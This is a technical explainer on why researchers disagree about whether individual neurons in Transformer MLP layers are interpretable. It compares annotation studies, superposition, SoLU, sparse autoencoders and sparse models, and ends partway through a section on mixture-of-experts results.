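# Why researchers disagree about whether individual neurons in Transformer MLP layers are interpretable: models, methods or definitions

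## The disagreement and the concepts needed to follow it

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are Transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A Transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which then processes the vector at each token separately. The MLP block has a hidden layer, a list of often several thousand numbers that the model computes afresh for every token. Each position in that list is an MLP neuron. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what a model does from its internal computations, disagree about whether a single neuron stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a date.

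In June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described conflicting evidence about whether individual neurons are interpretable. Their paper, *Softmax Linear Units*, proposed a new activation function meant to make neurons easier to read, and its review of earlier work cited several published studies that had found meaning in individual neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated each neuron as a stored text pattern paired with a prediction, and their annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron they sampled. Dai and colleagues had explored "knowledge neurons" that encode specific facts. But the Anthropic group had found MLP neurons hard to interpret in ordinary Transformers, and gathered from conversations that other researchers had too. They reported this because negative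 results often go unpublished, so the literature could make neurons look easier to interpret than most people found them. They also cited a published warning from Bolukbasi and colleagues that neurons can look interpretable merely because the researcher reads only the examples that activate them most strongly, drawn from a narrow dataset.

Elhage and colleagues then suggested that the underlying models, the methods, or "differences in the relevant definition of interpretability" might explain the gap, but said it was unclear how much each contributed. They gave this diagnosis in a single sentence, and their paper reports no experiment designed to decide between the three explanations.

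The question is still open more than four years later. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general belief that neurons are not an interpretable basis for analysis, then reports evidence against part of it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) also starts from this view and concludes that neurons are "a stronger basis for interpretability than commonly assumed". Following the disagreement requires some technical terms, most of which describe simple arithmetic.

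### What one neuron computes

An MLP block receives a vector x, the model's current representation of one token, and multiplies it by a matrix W. It passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function f, which gives the hidden activations h = f(Wx). Each neuron owns one row of W, its input weights, and one output vector v. The block multiplies every output vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results:

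MLP output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

Geva and colleagues call a neuron's input weights a "key" and its output vector a "value", because the input weights determine when the neuron fires and the output vector determines what it then outputs. As an example, a toy block has three neurons, the input x = (2, 1) and no constant bias terms. Its activation function f is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

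| Neuron | Input weights | Weights times x | Activation | Output vector | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (1, −1) | (3, −3) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

Neuron 1 has an activation of 3 on this token and adds (3, −3). Neuron 2 has an activation of 0, so its large output vector has no effect. The MLP output is the sum of all contributions, (3, −1). The model adds this to the residual stream, the running vector that every block reads from and writes to, changing it from (2, 1) to (5, 0).

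Each of the two coordinates of the MLP output is a sum of contributions from neurons, not a neuron itself. The −1 in the second coordinate combines −3 from neuron 1 with 2 from neuron 3, so a name for that coordinate would describe a mixture. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, x has 1,024 coordinates and each MLP block has 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536 neurons. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so each active neuron is usually one of hundreds contributing to the output.

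Different models use different functions for f. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) introduced a smoother alternative to the ReLU, GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With a GELU, the three toy activations would be about 3.00, −0.16 and 0.84, so neuron 2 would have a small negative activation instead of zero.

In a gated MLP, each neuron has two sets of input weights instead of one. One set gives a number g, the other a number u, and the neuron's activation is f(g) × u. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions named after their choice of f. ReGLU uses the ReLU, GEGLU the GELU, and SwiGLU the Swish function, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input. Shazeer found that gated MLPs generally predicted text better than ungated ones, but did not explain why. The gains were enough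 to make the design common. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use SwiGLU.

Gating affects how neurons are labelled because a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. If g is 3 and u is −2, for example, a ReGLU neuron has an activation of −6, a value no ReLU neuron can take. The texts that produce strongly negative activations need not resemble those that produce strongly positive ones, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. Gating can also reduce the number of neurons to label. The extra weight matrix adds parameters, and Shazeer kept the total constant by cutting the hidden layer from 3,072 neurons to 2,048.

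### Why anyone expects neurons to mean something

A vector's coordinates need not mean anything. The residual stream, for example, has no special set of axes. Rotating every vector in it and adjusting the surrounding weight matrices to compensate would change every coordinate but leave the model's outputs identical.

The hidden layer of an MLP block is different, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Before the ReLU, neurons 1 and 2 of the toy block hold the values (3, −1), and the ReLU turns them into (3, 0). If the pair is first rotated by a quarter turn, it becomes (1, 3), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). Because the choice of axes affects the result, researchers say that the hidden layer has a privileged basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for the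 axes of a privileged basis and argue that it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable when there is such a basis. A privileged basis makes training somewhat more likely to align meaningful quantities with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

Sometimes a neuron seems to match a single concept very well. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage et al.) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that appears to fire precisely on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Because the model has only one layer, the neuron's output vector acts directly on the predictions, so researchers can also check the label against the neuron's effect on them. The neuron raises the probability of random mixed-case strings and lowers that of common English words, as the label would suggest. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to only one thing.

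Other neurons don't fit any such label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic.

The word "apparently" matters because features that look unrelated to people may still have something in common. Discussing an image-model neuron that responds to cat heads, car fronts and paws, Elhage and colleagues cannot rule out some deep commonality, though they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), goes further and allows for concepts that have no natural human description. Its definition of polysemanticity requires that two distinct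 concepts each produce large activations, and that interventions on those activations change the model's behaviour with respect to both. Most claims about polysemantic neurons rest on reading text examples, which can establish only the first condition.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. A "feature" is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of the term in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were not fully satisfied with any of them.

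The simplest demonstration in "Toy Models of Superposition" trains a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features are often present together, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

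Neighbouring arms of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. It registers at about −0.81 on the other two features, but a ReLU can remove negative readings. The remaining 0.31, called interference, does harm mainly when other features are active at the same time. Rare features seldom coincide, so storing extra features helps the network more than the interference hurts it. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can rise exponentially with the number of dimensions, so high-dimensional spaces have room for many more features.

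If MLP layers use superposition to represent more features than they have neurons, most neurons have to be polysemantic. But observing polysemantic neurons doesn't establish superposition, which is only one possible explanation for them. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat superposition in large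 language models as a hypothesis.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers who accept superposition have reason to stop reading neurons and look for the features behind them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It approximates each activation vector as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of learned directions:

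activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that stays the same for all inputs, and each f is the strength of one learned feature on the current token. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any given token. An SAE can have more features than the layer has neurons, which is necessary if superposition is real. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, and concentrated on a version with 4,096 learned features.

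A transcoder has nearly the same design as an SAE, but it learns to imitate what a layer does to its input instead of reconstructing a set of activations. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) feed it the vector that enters an MLP block and train it to produce the vector that comes out, again with a penalty that keeps most features off. One transcoder feature from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, seems to stand for Polish surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues inferred this from the weights alone, by calculating which tokens would most directly activate the feature. The top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski".

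### How to test the three explanations

A verdict such as "this neuron is interpretable" depends on at least five things: a model, a unit within it, a sample of text, a judge, and a rule for what passes. Changing the sample or the rule can change the verdict on the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's twenty strongest activations all fall on Korean text, while its mid-range activations are an even mix of Korean, HTTP requests and citations. A judge who sees the top twenty and requires one description to fit 80% of them will pass the neuron. The same judge, applying the same rule to twenty examples from across the full activation range, will fail it. If the rule requires only that some pattern recur in three examples, the neuron will pass on either sample. Both rules have close counterparts in published studies.

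Comparing the headline figures of two papers therefore does little to settle the disagreement, because the papers usually differ in several of the five parts at once. An experiment tests one explanation when it changes one part and holds the others fixed, for example by comparing two models under the same judge and rule, or one set of neurons on two samples of text. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar discipline across the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They hold that every inference about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it. They also treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis that needs testing, whether the unit is a neuron, a learned feature or a circuit (a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour).

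*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) provides direct evidence that the procedure matters. It brings 19 existing ways of scoring a neuron's description into one mathematical framework and applies basic sanity checks to their metrics. Many common choices fail, including scoring a description only on inputs that strongly activate the neuron.

The five parts do not fit neatly into the three explanations of 2022. The model belongs to the first explanation, and the text sample and the judge are mostly matters of method. The pass rule is close to a definition of "interpretable", and so is the text sample if a researcher requires a label to fit weak activations as well as strong ones. The unit is also hard to place. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction or a node in a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to genuine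 disagreement about the right level of analysis.

More than one explanation can be correct, because models, methods and definitions can all differ between two studies. Their effects can also depend on each other. Suppose an activation function makes only a neuron's strong activations easier to interpret. More neurons would then be judged interpretable by people who read only text that activates the neuron strongly, but perhaps not by people who read text from the full range of activations. Elhage and colleagues came to have a similar concern about their own measurements in *Softmax Linear Units*. In such a case, how much the model matters depends on which text the judges read.

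## Two annotation studies that reached opposite impressions

In the studies by Geva et al. and Elhage et al., people read the texts on which a neuron fired most strongly and looked for something the texts had in common. Geva's annotators found a pattern in every neuron, while Elhage's judged only about a third of the neurons in ordinary Transformers interpretable. Much of that gap probably comes from how each group defined success, although the studies also differ in other ways.

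### The study of 160 keys

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, which Baevski and Auli (2018) had trained for *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*. Its training data was WikiText-103, about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Geva's group drew 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total, and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations.

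For each neuron, one graduate student in natural language processing then read the 25 prefixes and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. Geva and colleagues reasoned that three matches would be unlikely among sentences drawn at random. The student marked which prefixes contained each pattern and classed the pattern as shallow (such as a repeated word) or semantic (a recurring topic). A prefix could contain several patterns.

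The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 per neuron on average. Depending on the layer, 65% to 80% of the prefixes contained at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated the lower nine layers. One neuron in layer 1 fired on prefixes ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in the higher layers. One neuron in layer 16 fired on passages about television shows, even though the passages had no obvious wording in common.

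Geva and colleagues also tested this trend without annotators. They took 1,600 neurons, deleted the first, the last or a random token from each neuron's top 50 examples, and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token changed it more than deleting the first, but the effect of deleting the last token was smaller in the upper layers, as expected if those neurons respond less to particular words. The result supports the distinction between shallow and semantic layers, but it doesn't show whether a neuron responds to one pattern or several.

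### The two-minute test at Anthropic

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a neuron's activations "reliably correspond to a coherent, articulable property of the input". Establishing this properly takes a lot of work (they cite two earlier papers devoted to a handful of neurons in an image model), so they settled for a faster test of whether a neuron suggests a plausible interpretation at first glance.

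Three of the paper's authors scored the neurons. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 snippets of a few paragraphs each, with the tokens that activated the neuron highlighted in shades of red. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. Their instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as examples. The annotators did not know which model a neuron came from. This mattered because the main purpose was to compare ordinary models with models that used SoLU, the group's own activation function. SoLU raised the share of neurons marked interpretable in most of the model sizes tested.

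The ordinary models came in five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, and the annotators scored 60 neurons from each. About 35% passed in the models with up to 40 layers, and 33% in the 64-layer model, which has about 50 billion parameters. With only 60 neurons per model, sampling error alone is about 12 percentage points either way, so the annotators could easily have missed a moderate effect of size. The overall rate of roughly a third is more reliable because it is based on 300 neurons.

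Elhage and colleagues expected that a reader with two minutes would sometimes miss a subtle pattern and sometimes accept one that a longer investigation would refute. Their annotators saw text on which the neuron fired, but rarely text that fitted the proposed rule and left the neuron inactive. A neuron labelled "music" might therefore respond to only some kinds of music. Geva's study has the same weakness, because its annotators also read only the text that produced the strongest activations.

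### Applying the 80% rule to Geva's neurons

With 25 prefixes per neuron, the Anthropic rule would require a single pattern to cover at least 20. Geva and colleagues published averages rather than counts for each neuron, so any rescoring is an inference from those averages that neither group reported.

Suppose a typical neuron has three or four patterns that together cover 18 of its 25 prefixes, near the middle of the published range. If no prefix contains more than one pattern, each pattern covers an average of about five prefixes, or 20%, far below the required 80%. Even with an uneven split, a neuron with three or more patterns fails if they don't overlap. A pattern that covers 20 prefixes leaves only five for the others, and two more patterns would need at least six. Since the neurons had an average of 3.6 patterns, most of the 160 would probably fail without overlap.

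This is less certain because patterns can overlap. One neuron in layer 6 fired on prefixes about the military that ended in "base" or "bases". An annotator could record both a semantic pattern and a shallow one for those prefixes, so two recorded patterns don't necessarily mean that the neuron responds to two different things. If patterns overlap enough, a neuron can have four of them and still pass because one covers 20 prefixes.

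The coverage figures don't resolve this either. In a layer where patterns cover 65% of the prefixes, as many as seven of the ten sampled neurons could pass if the other three had very low coverage. In a layer with 80% coverage, all ten could pass. Such extreme distributions seem unlikely, but the published averages don't rule them out.

Geva and colleagues printed the full annotation for one neuron, number 895 in layer 5, and it passes. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 (84%) end with the word "press". The annotator also recorded a pattern of text related to the press or news in four prefixes, three of which also end with "press". Together, the two patterns cover 22 prefixes (88%). But this neuron is atypical, because it has fewer patterns than the average neuron and higher coverage than the average in any layer.

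To rescore the study exactly, we would need the same table for the other 159 neurons. Annotators had to mark the patterns in every prefix, so they must have produced this information. We could then score most neurons by the size of their largest pattern. The descriptions would matter too, because the Anthropic rule allowed broad categories, and a judge might merge two of Geva's patterns into one.

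Rescoring in the opposite direction is harder, because the Anthropic annotators recorded only a pass or a fail for each neuron. A failed neuron could have had several clear patterns or none. A polysemantic neuron, such as the one that responds to both citations and Korean text, could fail the 80% rule and still satisfy Geva's. If many failed neurons were like this, Geva's rule would have passed most of the neurons that Anthropic's annotators rejected.

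### Several patterns in one neuron

Geva and colleagues proposed that each neuron captures "a particular pattern (or set of patterns)". A neuron that captures several unrelated patterns would count as polysemantic, so finding a pattern in every neuron is compatible with most of them being polysemantic. An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron may even be evidence that most are.

Whether a neuron that responds to several patterns is polysemantic depends on how the patterns relate to each other. Elhage and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons from the broader class of "multi-faceted" neurons, which respond to several distinct cases that may belong together. Their example is a grocery store neuron that responds to both the sign outside and the rows of goods inside. Geva's annotators counted patterns but did not rate how closely they were related, so the average number of patterns per neuron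 doesn't show how many neurons were polysemantic.

The "press" neuron shows how difficult that judgement can be. Some of its prefixes are about players pressing buttons, some are about journalists, and one describes a wrestling move called a Gorilla press. A judge who accepts a repeated word as a pattern would call the neuron monosemantic, but one looking for a shared meaning would find at least three meanings. The number of patterns also depends on the threshold, which is three prefixes. Two of the remaining prefixes end in "switched", so a threshold of two would add another pattern.

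Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, applied Geva's method to two models trained on program code and got more mixed results. They read the 50 examples that most strongly activated each selected neuron and could label many of the neurons, including one in layer 26 that responded to code about images. They labelled others polysemantic, including one in layer 29 that fired on code that reads data from a buffer, on a class declaration and on a comment about an image. They chose most of the neurons by searching the examples for particular libraries and programming concepts, so their study doesn't estimate how common either kind of neuron is.

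Even their use of "polysemantic" is open to disagreement. They called a neuron in layer 18 polysemantic because its examples involved labels, byte arrays and Euler angles (which describe rotations), and they saw no single concept behind these. Yet all three printed examples convert data into an array. Three examples out of 50 can't show that the neuron detects this conversion, but a more lenient reader might have recorded it as one pattern.

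### What else differed

The gap can't be attributed to the pass rule alone, because the two groups also studied different models and gave different material to different people.

| | Geva and colleagues | Elhage and colleagues, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 16 layers, 247 million parameters | 1 to 64 layers, up to about 50 billion parameters |
| Training text | Wikipedia | A broad mixture that includes web pages and books |
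| Activation function | ReLU | GELU, the function that SoLU replaces |
| Tokens | Whole words | Words and pieces of words |
| What annotators read | 25 sentence prefixes | About 20 snippets of a few paragraphs |
| Annotators | Graduate students, one per neuron | Three of the paper's authors |
| Rule | A pattern recurs in at least 3 prefixes | One rule explains at least 80% of the strongest firings |
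| Result | All 160 neurons have a pattern | About 35% of neurons pass |

Several of these differences could have made Geva's neurons easier to label. A prefix that ends in a whole word gives the annotator an obvious place to look, whereas a word fragment may mean little by itself. Wikipedia is also more uniform than a mixture of web pages and books. Judging by Baevski and Auli's published settings, training went through the Wikipedia text roughly 180 times, and Geva and colleagues took their examples from that same text. Some neurons may have adapted to the repeated phrases, though neither paper tests this.

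The time annotators spent could also matter. Anthropic's annotators had at most two minutes per neuron, while those in a later study by Geva's group, who had a similar task, took 8.5 minutes on average. That study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), also gives some idea of how much the model matters, because it applied the same rule for identifying patterns to two models. It examined neurons' output vectors instead of the text that activates them. The researchers listed the 30 tokens each vector promotes most strongly, and graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens.

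In the same Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the listed tokens belonged to a pattern. In GPT-2, which uses sub-word tokens and the GELU activation, the figure was 37%. The students also found patterns in random vectors, but far fewer (22.7% for the Wikipedia model and 16% for GPT-2). Subtracting these baselines narrows the gap between the models from about 18 percentage points to about 11.

Even in this comparison, part of the remaining gap may reflect how easy the token lists were to read rather than how the models work internally. GPT-2's vocabulary contains fragments such as "parency" and "iquette", which are hard to classify without context. For the Wikipedia model, the researchers also gave students a short dictionary or Wikipedia description of each token where they could find one, and added a separate category for names. The percentages are also shares of tokens, not neurons, so they can't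 be subtracted from the gap between Geva's 100% and Anthropic's 35%.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) later applied Geva's approach to a modern model with gated MLPs, Google's Gemma-2-2B, in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. Unlike in Geva's study, the annotator could class a neuron as uninterpretable, meaning that it had no clear activation pattern. One author read the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 neurons sampled from layer 13, and classed six neurons as superficial, eight as conceptual and 36 as uninterpretable, so 28% had a recognisable pattern.

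That is close to Anthropic's 35%, and with only 50 neurons the difference could easily be chance. The option to reject neurons may not have caused the drop from Geva's 100%, since the model and the number of texts also changed. Ye and colleagues drew a much more favourable conclusion than Elhage and colleagues had drawn from a similar result. They judged the neurons reasonably interpretable because features from a sparse autoencoder did little better in the same test, with 15 out of 50 recognisable compared with 14 out of 50 neurons.

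## What the model contributes: activation function, size, depth and sparsity

The cleanest way to find out how a model's design and size affect the interpretability of its neurons is to train models that differ in one respect and test their neurons in the same way. Elhage and colleagues did this with a new activation function, and several groups have since done it with models that use only a few of their neurons or weights at a time. Design greatly affects interpretability, but the effect of size is less clear because different tests give conflicting results.

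### Replacing the GELU with a softmax

A GELU multiplies each neuron's input by a factor between 0 and 1, and the factor depends on that input alone. SoLU, the softmax linear unit, computes the factor from the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax raises e to the power of each input and divides the results by their sum, so the factors in a layer add up to 1. In a layer of four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the powers are about 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which sum to 114.6. Each input of 4 therefore gets a factor of 0.476 and each input of 1 gets a factor of 0.024. The table shows this example and two others from the paper. The paper rounds the first two outputs to (2, 0, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0).

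| Inputs | Softmax factors | SoLU output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the second row, one neuron carries the whole signal and keeps 95% of it, whereas in the third, four neurons share the signal and each keeps only 25% of its share. Spreading a feature over many neurons therefore weakens its output, so training should favour giving each important feature its own neuron.

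The first SoLU models seemed much easier to interpret, but they predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Larger models lost more performance. The superposition hypothesis predicts this loss, since a model that can't share neurons between features has room for fewer features. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. A LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a layer's activations on each token and divides by their standard deviation. With this addition, SoLU models of every size performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger. They still read the neurons' activations before the LayerNorm.

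### The blinded comparison

The annotators scored 660 neurons in total: the 300 from ordinary models, 60 from each of five SoLU models of the same sizes, and 60 from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. In the models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

With 60 neurons on each side, the sampling error on a difference is about 17 percentage points either way. For the four smaller sizes combined, it is about 9 points, so their 25-point gain is well beyond what chance would explain. The 64-layer model gained 9 points, so the true effect at that size could be anything from a small loss to a gain as large as in the smaller models. Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp transition at 64 layers, but the drop from 25 points to 9 is only about 1.6 standard errors,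 and a larger sample might not reproduce it.

The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the ordinary 16-layer model and the SoLU model. If that is accurate, the softmax accounts for only part of the improvement, but sixty neurons are too few to estimate how much.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) also reports evidence that activation functions matter. A language model wrote and scored descriptions of neurons, and the scores were better for models trained with different activation functions.

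### What the LayerNorm may hide

Elhage and colleagues raised a serious objection to their own result. A LayerNorm gives the same output if every activation in the layer shrinks by the same factor, so it turns both (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1). When SoLU suppresses a feature because it is spread over many neurons, the LayerNorm can therefore restore it to full size. The model may store some features in single neurons with large activations and many others in patterns of small activations, where people who look only at the strongest activations won't see them.

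To check this, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, but the researchers had the same impression from a variety of others. They wrote that SoLU makes some features easier to study but may make others harder to find than in an ordinary model. They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the two-minute test, because it shows only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly.

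In the paper's formula, all neurons in a layer share the same softmax denominator on a given token, and the LayerNorm cancels any shared factor. Replacing SoLU with x × exp(x) would therefore leave the model's predictions unchanged. But the denominator varies between tokens, so the ranking of a neuron's text examples would change.

Suppose a layer has four neurons. On one token, the first neuron's input is 4 and the others' are 0. On another token, all four inputs are 5. The first neuron's activation is larger on the second token with x × exp(x) (742 against 218), but larger on the first token with SoLU (3.79 against 1.25). SoLU tends to move text on which a neuron fires almost alone to the top of the list, and such text may be easier to label. An annotator could therefore judge the same neuron differently in two models that behave identically. None of the 660 neurons came from such a pair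 of models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Equal performance with different neurons

Neurons can differ in interpretability even between models with the same activation function. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks to recover 512 artificial features from 64 input numbers. Because they had created the features, they could measure monosemanticity without annotators. They presented each feature alone, divided a neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all features, and called the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

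Networks with 1,024 neurons trained at different learning rates reached the same loss (prediction error) but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. Starting the neurons with negative biases, so that weak inputs did not activate them, made the networks highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested.

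In this case, having interpretable neurons did not reduce performance. But the networks had twice as many neurons as features, and a language model with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron. Jermyn and colleagues also found that adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic but required more computation.

### Keeping only a few neurons active

SoLU weakens small activations without removing them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) removed them. After a ReLU, each MLP layer of their model keeps the eight largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. They trained the model, which has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

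The researchers used the same automated test to score 100 neurons from each model in the comparison. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron based on the text that activated it most strongly, then used the description to classify 20 new examples, ten on which the neuron fired and ten on which it did not. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
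|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scores 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss. The relative difference is larger when scores are measured from chance, with the sparse model 0.366 above it and the dense model 0.105 above. Extra width explains little of this difference, since the equally wide dense model scores only 0.667. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons from the sparse model by hand, at several activation levels, and found a specific concept for each. One neuron responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

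The main drawback of sparsity here is that the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer to match the loss of a dense one. The researchers trained 35 models of different widths and levels of sparsity and fitted a formula to their losses. According to the formula, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider compensates for this. It is unknown whether the formula holds beyond small models trained on children's stories.

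They then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers (distillation). The dense layer reproduced the sparse layer's output with a normalised squared error of about 8%, but its neurons were mixtures of the sparse ones. The researchers recorded which neurons were active together and estimated that about 150 sparse neurons account for 80% of what a typical dense neuron represents, and that about 20 dense neurons account for 80% of what a typical sparse neuron represents.

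One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated roles. One fires on "own" and promotes words for body parts, and another fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time. The dense neurons' input and output weights also resembled weighted averages of the corresponding sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled baseline.

This experiment is unusually direct evidence that two layers can compute nearly the same thing with very different neurons. Some mixing was inevitable because the dense layer had only one neuron for every eight in the sparse layer. It doesn't show that dense language models form polysemantic neurons in the same way, since they learn from text rather than by imitating a sparse layer.

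### Removing most of the weights

A different approach is to limit the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code with most weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

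The researchers designed 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with the rest of the model fixed at average values. Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with comparable loss. The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 components and nine connections. One of its neurons detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double.

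Circuit size doesn't show whether individual neurons are interpretable, and Gao and colleagues don't report what share of neurons would pass an annotation test. When they checked components of the quotation-mark circuit on the full training distribution, some but not all were monosemantic. In more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several components that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Sparse models also require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

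### Splitting the layer into experts

Sparsity need not reduce performance, and many large models use a form of it for efficiency. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used sparse probing to compare 12 mixture-of-experts and dense models. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations, and a k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, one neuron tracks the concept closely.

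Single neurons in experts did better than single neurons in dense models for 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, program code and ordinary text. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts on each token. It also appeared in a comparison of OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) also found an advantage for experts at k = 1.

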